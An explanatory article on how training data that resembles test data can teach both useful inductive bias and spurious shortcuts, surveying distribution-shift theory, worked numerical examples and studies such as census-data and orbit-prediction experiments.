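# The tradeoff between inductive bias and spurious bias in choosing how similar training data should be to test data

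## What similar training data teaches, and what it can teach by accident

The usual advice is to train a machine learning model on data that resembles the data it will be used on, because similar examples can teach the structure on which the task depends. But they can also teach regularities that hold only in that particular kind of data. Learning either one raises the score on a test that resembles the training data, so the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

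*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) repeats a stock example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. People photograph cows on pasture and camels in deserts, so a model can do well on ordinary photographs by using the colour of the ground. Such a model labels a cow on sand as a camel. Training it on more photographs from the same sources will improve its score on ordinary photographs but may not help it recognise a cow on sand.

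This tradeoff has no founding paper and no agreed name. Research on selecting training data, or on transfer from one dataset to another, deals mostly with the benefit of similarity. Several separate literatures cover the harm. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list shortcuts, dataset biases, group robustness and simplicity bias among the names for it. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, complain that people have worked on the same problem independently under different terms.

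### Training and test distributions

The training set is a finite sample from the training distribution, an unlimited supply of inputs paired with their correct labels. The test examples come from the test distribution. Test data is in-distribution (ID) if the two distributions are the same and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they differ. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) writes the OOD condition as an inequality between the joint distributions of inputs X and labels Y, so any difference counts, such as another camera, another hospital, longer sentences, or rarer animals.

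Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes between training and test, but the correct label for each input stays the same, so P(Y | X) does not change. For example, cows on sand are rare in the training photographs, but their correct label is still "cow". *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language processing, points out that P(Y | X) describes the task, so the task stays the same under covariate shift.

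*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives three reasons why a model with a tiny error on its training distribution might fail on another. The new inputs may lie in a region that the training data did not cover, the labels may follow a different rule, or the model may rely on a shortcut that predicted the label only in the original data. Making the training data more like the test data directly addresses a gap in coverage, and also a changed rule if the similarity extends to the labels. The benefit is less clear for shortcuts, because the test cannot reveal a shortcut if both datasets share the accidental correlation that makes it work.

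The label "OOD" therefore carries little information by itself. Researchers commonly use one OOD test set per task and take a high score on it as a sign that the model does not rely on accidental regularities. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested whether performance on one such set correlates with performance on another, after controlling for in-distribution performance. The remaining correlation was positive for some pairs of test sets and negative for others, and the sign could differ between language models.

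### Why no learner can do without a bias

Examples alone never determine which rule a learner should adopt. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and Desjardins, 1995) shows this with a learner that must predict which blocks will stay put on a table. Stability depends on shape, but the learner is not told this and is given each block's size, colour and shape. Its two examples are a small blue cube that stays put and a small red sphere that rolls off. A learner biased towards size and colour over shape may learn that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. A learner that uses only shape will learn that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both rules fit both examples, but the first predicts that a small blue sphere will stay on the table and the second predicts that it will roll off.

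A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule to another when both fit the data. Without one, it could not choose an answer for the blue sphere. More examples eliminate some of the competing rules, but any finite set of examples leaves infinitely many. According to the "no-free-lunch" theorems, no learner beats another on a uniform average over all possible problems, but Gordon and Desjardins add that one learner may well be better on the problems that actually occur.

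A learner's inductive bias can matter more than the data. In the essay *Inductive Bias*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines drawing three balls from an urn of ten red and white balls, and all three are red. A learner that assumes the urn started with five balls of each colour puts the chance that the next ball is red at 2/7. A learner that assumes an unknown proportion of red, with every proportion equally likely beforehand, puts it at 4/5. If the learner assumes that each ball independently had a one-in-four chance of being red, the chance stays at 1/4 after the three draws. Yudkowsky concludes that a correct inductive bias speeds up learning and an incorrect one is worse than none.

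Some of this bias is built into the learner. Gordon and Desjardins distinguish the language in which a learner can express rules (such as shape only) from the order in which it searches through them (such as simple ones first). Ye and colleagues give the modern example of convolutional networks, a standard design for images, which favour local patterns and treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

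A learner can also acquire its bias from earlier data. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2011) places the learner in an environment of related tasks and has it search for a set of candidate rules that contains good solutions to many of them. Under certain restrictions, a set that works for enough training tasks will also work for new tasks from the same environment, and the learner may then need much less data for each. This is the most attractive benefit of similar training data, because it helps the learner with new tasks of the same kind as well as the ones it trained on.

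Good performance on the training task does not prove that the head start exists. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) treat a pretrained model's inductive bias as the functions it tends to learn from a small amount of new data. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits that obeyed Newton's laws. It predicted trajectories accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. The forces it predicted were wrong, and the formula that best described them was a nonsensical law of gravity that varied with the slice of data. The training data was extremely similar to the orbit-prediction test, but that test did not require the law of force, and the model seems to have relied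 on piecemeal rules of thumb.

In the blocks example, shape is a core feature, meaning that its relation to the label holds in every setting of interest. Colour is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in all of those settings. A model that relies on spurious features has a spurious bias, which much of the literature calls shortcut learning. When a shape rule and a colour rule both fit the training data, the inductive bias determines which one the model learns. If the model learns the colour rule, it has a spurious bias. Ye and colleagues warn more generally that an inductive bias that matches the spurious patterns in a dataset makes the problem worse.

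One blue sphere that rolls off the table would show that the correct rule is about shape, not color. But if all the blocks come from a toy set whose maker paints every cube blue and every sphere red, neither a thousand more blocks from that set nor a test on them can separate the two rules.

### Similar in which respect?

Datasets are similar only with respect to particular features. If every conceivable property counted, however contrived, any two things would share as many properties as any other two, and "similar" would mean nothing. Anyone measuring train-test similarity therefore has to specify which features count. Training data can be close to test data in topic, wording, source, or the rule that connects inputs to labels, and it can be close in one of these and far in the others.

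Even similarity measures that sound interchangeable can select different data. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) retrieved the three nearest training reports for each test report, once by structure and once by meaning. For most test reports, the two lists had no report in common. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used each of several measures of word use to select the closest fifth of a large collection of web text, and calculated the overlap between two selections as the number of documents in both divided by the number in either. The selections made by a measure based on single words and its counterpart based on pairs of neighbouring words overlapped at 0.143 in one collection and 0.104 in another, close to the 0.111 expected from two random selections of that size. Only the single-word measure correctly ranked three text collections,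 on all nine tasks, by the accuracy of models trained on them.

Tasks can share a procedure but little wording. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025) found that in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores described in text, descriptions and recorded solutions that share a procedure have only 2.2 to 2.8% of their word units in common. It also found that the "seen" tasks were, on average, almost as similar in meaning to the "unseen" tasks held back for testing (0.3186) as they were to each other (0.3227). Someone told only that a model had succeeded on unseen tasks would therefore overestimate how much those tasks differed from the seen ones.

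*Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) derived two measures of similarity between visual puzzles from two ways of training a model. In each puzzle, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Under one measure, the closest pairs of training and test puzzles had no apparent rule in common. Under the other, the closest pairs clearly shared a rule, and the closest pair was a single puzzle that appeared under different names in the training and test sets. Exact duplicates are easy to find if someone looks for them. Soft contamination, where the training data contains items with the same content as test items in different words, is harder to find because a search for matching wording misses it.

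Training data from the same source as the test data deserves particular suspicion. Bell and Wang describe a study of pneumonia detection from chest X-rays at three American hospitals. Before taking the image, technicians place a small metal token on the patient, in a position that varies by hospital. The model learned to detect the token, whose position carried information about how common the disease was. Training data from the same hospitals as the test data includes this token along with the patients, machines and disease that a developer might want represented.

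### The tradeoff in numbers

An invented example makes the tradeoff exact. A model has to choose between two labels, both equally common, on the basis of two features. The core feature agrees with the correct label 85% of the time, everywhere. The spurious feature agrees with it 95% of the time in the training data and a fraction q of the time at test. Given the label, the two features are independent, so an error in one says nothing about an error in the other. In 10,000 training examples one would expect these counts:

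| | Spurious feature right | Spurious feature wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature right | 8,075 | 425 |
| Core feature wrong | 1,425 | 75 |

The core and spurious features disagree in 1,850 examples, and the spurious feature is right in 1,425 of those, or 77%. The best rule for the training data therefore follows the spurious feature whenever the two disagree. When they agree, both give the same prediction, so this rule ignores the core feature. Comparing log-odds leads to the same rule. Because the features are independent given the label, and the labels are equally common, the evidence from the two features adds up. A feature that is right with probability p contributes log(p/(1−p)) toward the label it indicates. This is 1.73 for the core feature and 2.94 for the spurious one, so the spurious feature determines the prediction whenever they disagree.

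A rule that copies the spurious feature has test accuracy q, the fraction of test examples where that feature matches the label. A rule that uses only the core feature is 85% accurate whatever the value of q.

| Agreement of the spurious feature at test (q) | Rule learned from the training data | Core-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 85% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 85% |
| 0.85 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 85% |
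| 0.05 | 5% | 85% |

The model and its training data are identical in every row. The same regularity helps when q is above 0.85 and hurts when it is below, so whether the model should have learned it depends on where people will use the model. Even in the top row, the average hides poor worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, usually the one in which the spurious feature misleads. The learned rule scores 0% on that subgroup at every value of q, while the core-only rule still scores 85%.

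Now suppose the developer can choose the training data. If the spurious feature agrees with the label less than 85% of the time in training, the best rule switches to the core feature. On a test with q = 0.95, a model trained on matching data scores 95% and one trained on data with this weaker agreement scores 85%, so matching appears to gain ten points. But in a setting where q is 0.5, the matched model scores 35 points lower than the other. The matched model is therefore worse on average once more than about 22% of its use is in such settings, and the developer cannot detect this from scores on the original test. A similar pattern occurs with real images. In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025), when the share of white trucks in the training data rose from 0.75 to 0.9, truck accuracy rose by 4.2% while the truck score on an unbiased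 test fell by 21%.

The example assumes unlimited data and a learner that finds the best rule. Under those assumptions, no training distribution can give lower test error than the test distribution itself. Theorems that bound test error by the distance between the two distributions also support keeping them similar. With limited data or an imperfect learner, matching the test distribution is no longer guaranteed to be best, and a difference between training and test sometimes lowers test error. Such a difference is called a positive distribution shift.

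It also matters that the spurious feature is the better predictor in this training data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies the opposite case, in which the core feature predicts the training labels perfectly and the spurious one does so imperfectly. The best rule there ignores the spurious feature, so a model that relies on it does so because of its inductive bias, such as a preference for features that are simple to learn. A better learning method might fix that, but it would not help in the 85/95 case, where a perfect learner would follow the spurious feature. The developer then has to change the data or the goal of training.

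The feature in the last row of the table agrees with the label only 5% of the time, but it is highly informative to anyone who knows to reverse it. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) builds on this idea. One of its examples uses images of digits in which shape indicates the right label 75% of the time. Colour is more informative but spurious, because its relationship to the label changes between settings. The paper proves that a model can learn to use colour in a new setting without any true labels, so long as shape and colour are independent given the label. The model treats its shape-based predictions as provisional labels and learns from them how colour relates to the label in that setting.

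### What makes a feature spurious

To statisticians, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Machine learning researchers rarely use that definition. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in 12 (4%). The others objected to a correlation because it fails to generalize (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or is not what a human would use (18%), with some papers giving more than one reason. Bell and Wang also show why causality is a poor test of what a model should use. The tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but a model might still predict tides fairly well from night-time brightness, because both will keep following the moon.

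*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) argues that the causal and stability-based readings can mostly be reconciled. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with praise in a set of restaurant reviews. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a complaint. How often people praise a given dish varies from place to place, but the meanings of words rarely do, so correlations without a causal basis are the most likely to fail to hold elsewhere. However, no statistic computed from the reviews can identify these correlations, because nearly every word correlates with the verdict unless the frequencies of dishes, negations and adjectives happen to balance exactly. Identifying them requires knowledge of the subject.

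A model may need a feature even if it tends to rely on that feature too heavily. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) compare two standard examples in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* A film director's name has no bearing on whether a review is favourable, so a model should ignore it. Models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another rely too heavily on the word "not", but the question often can't be answered without it. Joshi and colleagues call such a feature necessary but not sufficient, and they found that removing it from a model's internal representations significantly hurt performance.

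Features of this kind also make failures hard to diagnose. Joshi and colleagues tested whether a language model predicts that one sentence follows from another whenever the two share most of their words. On sentence pairs where that rule gives the wrong answer, the model was right 56.2% of the time in a purpose-built challenge set and 93.6% in pairs from the same source as its training data. The challenge set contained grammatical constructions that were rare in the training data, so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the gap.

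Steinmann and colleagues argue that whether a feature is spurious depends on the intended task. Water in the background is spurious if the aim is to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds by their anatomy, but if the aim is to classify them by habitat, the background is relevant and the anatomy is spurious. They also reject Ye and colleagues' requirement that a spurious attribute be non-predictive of the label, since a correlation can be perfect in a dataset and still be unwanted. Their division of correlations by origin is more useful for choosing data. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, so a larger sample of the same world will keep that correlation. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation comes from how the pictures were collected, and a second, independent collection would probably remove it.

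Of these readings of "spurious", stability across settings is the most useful for questions about train-test similarity, because it concerns what happens when a model is used in a new setting. It leaves out correlations that are stable but harmful, which people may have good reasons to object to. It also requires anyone who calls a correlation spurious to name the settings, which Bell and Wang found that papers rarely do. If a correlation had to hold under every possible distribution, all correlations would be spurious. The metal token on the X-rays is a reliable predictor as long as the model stays in those three hospitals and the technicians keep their habits, but it becomes spurious when a fourth hospital installs the model.

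## Theory that favours similar training data

Since the mid-2000s, learning theorists have studied how much worse a model might do on data that differ from its training data, as when a fourth hospital installs the X-ray model. They usually prove an upper limit on test error that rises with the distance between the training and test distributions. Other theorems concern what a learner can carry over from related tasks, and how much inductive bias it needs on top of its data. All these results favour similar training data, but they use different measures of similarity, and by some of these measures, a model that relies on a shortcut counts as a success.

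### A limit on test error

Much of the later work starts from a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of existing users and then serves a new user. The filter comes from some class of rules, such as all those that add up weighted word counts. For every rule in the class,

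test error ≤ training-distribution error + ½D + λ

The training-distribution error is the rule's error rate on fresh email from the existing users. D is a divergence between the training and test distributions of email. Two rules in the class may disagree more often on one distribution than on the other, and ½D is the largest such gap for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the two distributions that a single rule in the class can achieve.

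The proof compares the chosen rule with the best joint rule, whose errors on the two distributions add up to λ. On the test distribution, the chosen rule can be wrong only where it disagrees with the best joint rule or where the best joint rule is itself wrong. The two rules disagree on the test distribution at most ½D more often than on the training distribution. On the training distribution, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

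If the new user broadly agrees with everyone else about what spam is, some filter suits them all and λ is small. If the new user wants the newsletters that everyone else reports as spam, no filter suits both and λ is large. The theorem then gives only a weak guarantee, however closely the new user's email resembles everyone else's.

Estimating D requires only unlabelled inputs. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and the better the classifier does, the larger the estimate of D. Computing D exactly is intractable for linear rules, so this method gives a lower estimate. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* offers the first provably efficient tests, but for a narrower distance, measured relative to one fixed classifier. Estimating λ requires labelled test data, and a developer with enough of it would have little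 need for the other data.

Ben-David and colleagues tested their approach by training a linear model to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones using 1,600 common words and word pairs. They trained it on reviews of other products and tested it on reviews of clothing. Test error was higher when the training category was more distant from clothing. This supports the usual advice, though the result comes from one test category and a handful of training categories.

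The limits' numerical values, however, were useless. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss. The full theorem also includes an allowance for estimating D from a finite sample. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews per category, that allowance is nearly 10, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had far too little data for meaningful values and look only at the shape of the curves.

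Developers often also have a few labelled examples from the test distribution. Ben-David and colleagues worked out how a learner that trains on both kinds of data should weight them to make the limit lowest. With values close to those of the review data, the learner should ignore the other data once it has more than about 3,130 labelled test examples. This threshold is the complexity of the class of rules (1,601) divided by the square of the total distance (0.715). Above it, even an infinite amount of other data would not help, because dissimilar data cannot reduce the error below some positive amount. Below it, a large enough supply of other data helps. Halving the distance would raise the threshold to about 12,500, so closer data would remain useful to developers with more labelled test examples.

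### Why a higher limit need not mean a higher error

An upper bound on error can rise while the error stays the same. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs whose top-left pixel is always red, and is then tested on photographs where that pixel is yellow. One rule that fits the training data depends only on the animal. Another gives the same answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow.

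These two rules always agree in training and never agree at test, so if the class contains both, ½D is 1, its largest possible value. The animal rule makes no errors on either distribution, so λ is 0. The upper limit on test error is therefore 100% for both rules, though only the pixel-dependent rule reaches it.

The bound has to hold for every rule in the class, so the possibility of a bad rule raises the bound for the good ones. It is useful only if no rule in the class can tell the two distributions apart, and Aaronson and colleagues argue that this condition is virtually never met in the cases people care about. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg similarly describe earlier methods as either vacuous in practice or accurate on average but far too optimistic for a sizeable fraction of shifts.

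Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove a newer bound of the same family. It adds two terms to the training error. One is the shift in inputs, multiplied by how steeply the model's output can change as its input changes. The other is the shift in labels. Some older bounds define the shift in labels by comparing the two labelling rules at the same input, which is undefined where one of the distributions has no data. Chen and Xia instead pair training inputs with nearby test inputs and compare the labels within each pair, so they can estimate both terms from samples.

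In one of their simulations, they moved the test inputs steadily away from the training inputs. This had only a minor effect on test error because the model had already learned the labelling rule well, although the input term in the bound grows in proportion to the shift. They also studied a contest to predict the thermal stability of enzymes, where they trained on 60 enzyme families and tested on 120 others. They attribute the contest's poor results to large differences between families in how inputs relate to labels, which more similar inputs alone would not have fixed. None of these bounds conflicts with proofs that a mismatch can lower test error, since the error can lie any distance below an upper bound.

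### What related tasks can teach

The bounds above take the class of rules as given. In Baxter's theory, the learner chooses the class from a family of candidates, and that choice is its inductive bias. It picks the class whose best rules have the lowest average error on n training tasks, drawn at random from an environment of related tasks. Recognising handwritten characters, for example, is an environment with a separate task for each character. Removing small rotations from the image would help with all of these tasks, so a class of rules that includes this step has a good bias for the whole environment.

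For a neural network that uses the same learned features for every task, the number of examples needed per task is of the order of

a + b/n

Here a is the number that would be enough if the right features were already known, and b reflects the complexity of the feature sets from which the learner has to choose. With invented values of a = 100 and b = 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, the requirement is:

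| Tasks (n) | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 110,000 |

The tasks together supply the examples needed to find the features. If the number of tasks is of order *b*, the features will with high probability also suit new tasks from the same environment, and each new task then needs only about *a* examples. *Learning Model Bias* (Baxter, 1995) shows that the reduction in examples per task can range from none to *n*-fold. It is largest when most of what must be learned is in the shared features and little is specific to each task.

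In an experiment in the same paper, training on more tasks gave a network features that better separated its inputs. The inputs were strings of ten bits containing between one and four ones, and the answer to every task depended only on the number of ones. A network that learned one task from 131 examples generalized perfectly on that task, but its internal features did not separate strings with two, three and four ones, because the task gave the same answer for all of them. With five tasks and only 31 examples of each, the features separated the counts fairly well, and with 13 tasks they did so perfectly.

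No test on the single task could have revealed the problem. Baxter concludes more generally that a bias learned from one task is likely to be specific to it. Training on a variety of related tasks encourages the learner to represent distinctions that a single task ignores. More data from the same task does not, although it makes the training data a better match for that task's test.

The guarantee covers only the average error over the environment, so individual tasks can still go badly. If the best rules in the learned class have an average error of 2%, up to a fifth of the tasks could have a best error of 10% or more. The general theorem also requires about 130,000 tasks, even in the easiest case, to estimate the average error to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Baxter expects the numbers needed in practice to be much smaller than this worst-case analysis implies, and the bit-string experiment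 supports this.

The important assumption for spurious bias is that new tasks come from the same environment as the training tasks. If every character came from one scanner, a step tuned to that scanner's flaws would lower the error on every character. By the theorem's standard the step would be a good bias, but it would fail on characters from another scanner.

### How much bias a task requires

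Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, ask how much inductive bias a task requires, wherever the bias comes from. Start with a very broad set of rules and discard those that do not fit the training data. The inductive bias complexity of the task is

−log(share of the remaining rules that reach the desired test error)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. For each bit, something other than the training data has to halve the set of candidates.

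The blocks on the table make a case small enough to work out in full. Ignore size, so that a block is either a cube or a sphere and either blue or red. A rule labels each of these four kinds of block as stable or unstable, which makes 16 possible rules. The training data consists of blue cubes, which stay put, and an equal number of red spheres, which roll off. Four rules fit:

- Cubes are stable (the correct rule).
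- Blue blocks are stable.
- Only blue cubes are stable.
- Everything except red spheres is stable.

Suppose that a fraction s of the test blocks are of unseen kinds, half of them blue spheres and half red cubes. The remaining test blocks are half blue cubes and half red spheres. The shape rule then has no errors, the colour rule has an error of s, and the other two rules each have an error of s/2. If the desired test error is 10% or less, the results are:

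| Unseen kinds at test (s) | Fitting rules that pass | Inductive bias complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 4 | 0 bits |
| 0.15 | 3 of 4 | 0.42 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 of 4 | 2 bits |

In this example, s is also the Wasserstein distance between the training and test data, the measure that Boopathy and colleagues use. This is the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Turning a blue cube into a blue sphere changes one feature, and a fraction s of the blocks need such a change.

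Their theorem generalises the link to distance. Under some smoothness assumptions, every rule that fits the training data and lies within a certain radius of the true rule reaches the desired test error. The radius is inversely proportional to the Wasserstein distance. Halving the distance doubles the radius, which then contains at least as many of the fitting rules, so the upper limit on the required inductive bias stays the same or falls.

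Similar training data can therefore stand in for inductive bias, but it can also fail to rule out shortcuts. In the table, the colour rule passes at s = 0, along with every other rule that fits the training data. The complexity is zero there because the test no longer separates these rules. A rule counts as generalizing if it does well on the chosen test distribution, even if it is a shortcut.

The distance is not zero even when the training examples come from the test distribution, because a finite sample leaves gaps. Boopathy and colleagues estimate that the distance shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/m), where N is the number of examples and m is the number of independent dimensions along which the inputs vary. With m = 20, halving the distance takes about a million times as many examples. They estimate that ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, requires around 10^41 bits of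 inductive bias, and adding many orders of magnitude more images hardly changed the scale of that estimate. They do not present these figures as precise, and much of their size comes from the vast set of rules the calculation starts with.

The complexity in the blocks example also depends on the choice of that set. If the set contains only single-feature rules, only the shape and colour rules fit the training data, and the complexity at s = 0.5 drops from 2 bits to 1. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) make this dependence explicit in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, and replace the upper limit with a direct estimate based on the test errors of a sample of rules.

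### Similarity only in the features that the rules use

Restricting the learner to rules that use few features also gives a different kind of guarantee. Aaronson and colleagues call a rule k-sparse if it uses at most k of the n available features. If the true rule is k-sparse and the learner considers only k-sparse rules, then (v + k log n)/ε training examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors, make it very likely that every k-sparse rule that fits them all has an error of at most ε. Here v measures how complex the rules can be on any k features. The guarantee holds for the training distribution and for every test distribution that matches it on the features used by the true rule and the learned rule. The distributions can differ in any way on the other features, even if they have no input in common.

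The proof is short. The learned rule is wrong where it disagrees with the true rule, and whether they disagree depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution at test as in training, the rate of disagreement is also the same, and it is small by ordinary in-distribution theory. The learner does not need to know in advance which features matter. Not knowing adds the k log n term, which only doubles when the number of features n goes from a thousand to a million.

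An approximate match is enough if the learner has more data. If, on the features that the two rules use, any event with a probability of at least ε at test has at least a tenth of that probability in training, the learner needs somewhat more than ten times as many examples. When no rule fits the labels perfectly and the match is exact, the upper bound on test error is the best achievable training error plus Ben-David's λ plus ε.

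In the cat and dog example, the older bound was 100% for every rule. The new theorem covers the animal rule, because the features that rule uses have the same distribution in the test data as in the training data. The pixel-dependent rule uses one more feature, whose distribution has changed, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. This rule is wrong on every test image.

Likewise, once the learned rule uses a spurious feature, training and test data have to match on that feature too. Two models that fit the same training data equally well can therefore be safe on different sets of test distributions. A model that relies only on core features keeps its guarantee when the backgrounds and metal tokens change, but a model with a spurious bias keeps it only where the spurious feature behaves as it did in training, as in the top row of the 85/95 example.

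Training and test data have to match in their joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of features occurs. Suppose half the training blocks are blue cubes and half are red spheres. In the test set, half the blocks are cubes and half are blue, but shape and colour are unrelated. Each feature is as common as in training, so comparing the two datasets one feature at a time would show no difference. Yet a model that learned the colour rule gets half of the test blocks wrong.

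Sparsity excludes only needless additions, such as the dependence on the pixel. It gives no reason to prefer shape to colour, since each rule uses one feature. Which rule is sparser also depends on what counts as a feature. Suppose the input features were the pixel's colour and "the animal, reversed if the pixel is yellow", but not the animal itself. The bad rule would then use one feature and the good rule two. Aaronson and colleagues trace this difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue" (green until some date and blue afterwards). They partly address it by extending the theorem to rules that depend on a few directions in the input space, whatever coordinates describe it.

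*GRIT* (2025) treats reliance on unstable features as a matter of degree. For a linear model, it isolates the part of the test risk that comes directly from a shift in those features, and bounds this part using the size of the shift and the weight the model places on them. Choosing training data closer to one test reduces the shift for that test, but reducing the model's reliance on unstable features helps wherever they might shift and does not require data that reproduces the test distribution. *GRIT* uses pairs of examples to estimate which directions a model should ignore. Even a model that uses only stable features can do worse at test if the distribution of those features changes.

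Aaronson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in American census data on 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans. They trained models on 80% of the Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested the models on the remaining Californians and on the Texans. The data had 711 columns, 287 of them from the task's standard features. A penalty on large weights controlled how many columns each model used. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on the two income groups.

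| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Going from 102 columns to 702 made almost no difference to performance in California but lowered it by 9.5 percentage points in Texas. A developer with only Californian data would have had no reason to prefer the sparser model. The denser models used columns whose distributions differed more between the states, but very sparse models did worse in both. Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association, and they compared one column at a time, so they did not check the joint match that the theorem requires. Part of the fall may also come from their data preparation, which turned categories found only in California into columns of zeros for Texas.

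### Which data can rule out a shortcut

A learner still has to find out which features to use. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2026) assumes that the right features exist and studies what data a learner needs to identify them. The learner has a set of candidate descriptions of the input, such as "shape only" and "colour only". At least one description keeps the information needed to label the training data, places every test example near some training example, and puts examples close together only if they should have the same label. A learner that knew this description could label each test example by its nearest training neighbours. With enough training data, it would approach the lowest possible test error, even if the raw training and test inputs never overlapped.

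In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Bhattacharjee and colleagues work out when the learner can identify a suitable description. In the blocks example, the learner can reject colour if its training data includes even one blue sphere that rolls off.

Suppose the training data contains only blue cubes and red spheres, and the test blocks are green. The test blocks are far from all the training data in colour, so the learner can reject colour as soon as it sees them, without knowing which are stable.

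If the test blocks are blue spheres and red cubes, both descriptions place every test block close to a training block, but they imply opposite labels. The learner can't tell which labels are correct from any amount of training data or unlabelled test data, so it needs labels from the test distribution.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that these requirements are unavoidable. If a misleading description passes every check that the available data allows, then any learner that succeeds on the original problem will fail on some other problem that looks practically the same. With training data alone, its error there can exceed the best possible by more than 25 percentage points, and collecting more of the same data does not remove the risk.

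The learner may need only a few test labels, because it uses them to choose a description and relies on the training data for the rest. The number of labels needed grows with the distance dimension, the paper's measure of how varied the candidate descriptions are. If each candidate keeps K of the D input features, the distance dimension is at most K log D. The 2026 version derives bounds for linear maps and neural networks.

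All of these guarantees require a suitable description to be among the candidates, and no one can fully check that without labels from the test distribution.

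## Theory that favours a mismatch

Matching the test distribution is guaranteed to be best only with unlimited data and a perfect learner. Real learners have limited data and computing time, so it matters how much they learn from each example, and the examples they learn most from may not be the most common ones in the test data. A positive distribution shift, where training on a different distribution improves test performance, is therefore possible even when every label is correct and the data contains no shortcut.

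### Some examples teach more than others

Suppose a learner has to predict how far a spring stretches under a given weight. It hangs N weights on the spring, measures each stretch with the same typical error, and fits a straight line through zero. Half of the test weights are 1 kg and half are 3 kg.

The variance of the fitted slope is σ²/Σx², where σ² is the variance of one measurement error and Σx² is the sum of the squared training weights. The error in a prediction for weight x is x times the error in the slope, so the average squared test error is 5σ²/Σx², where 5 is the average of 1² and 3². If the training weights come from the test distribution, Σx² is about 5N and the error is about σ²/N. If the training weights are all 3 kg, Σx² is 9N and the error is 5σ²/9N, which is 44% lower. Predictions for 1 kg improve too, although the learner never trains on that weight.

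The mismatch helps here because the learner's inductive bias, the assumption that stretch is proportional to weight, is correct. If the spring became stiffer under heavy loads, a line fitted at 3 kg would be wrong at 1 kg, and no measurement in the training data would show the error.

*Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones* (González and Abu-Mostafa, 2015) showed that a mismatch can lower test error whatever function the learner has to learn. The dual distribution of a given test distribution is the training distribution that minimises test error, averaged over possible training sets, measurement noise and functions to learn.

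A small case from a doctoral thesis by the first of these researchers, *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning* (González Palacios, 2015), shows how different the two distributions can be. A learner fits a wave with two adjustable coefficients to three noisy examples. There are five possible inputs:

| Input | Share of the test distribution | Share of the dual distribution |
|---|---|---|
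| −3/4 | 0.333 | 0.467 |
| −1/4 | 0 | 0.114 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.114 |
| 1/4 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 0.305 |

Training on the dual distribution lowers the expected error from 1.58 to 1.14 times the noise variance. About 42% of its examples are at inputs that never occur at test, and it leaves out an input that makes up a third of the test. Every wave of this kind takes opposite values at −3/4 and 1/4, so an example at one of these inputs also gives the value at the other. Three examples cannot determine the wave if they are all at those two inputs or all at zero. This is the case for a third of the training sets drawn from the test distribution and about 18% of those drawn from the dual. The thesis assigns such sets the largest error found among the other sets, so the size of the gain depends partly on that convention.

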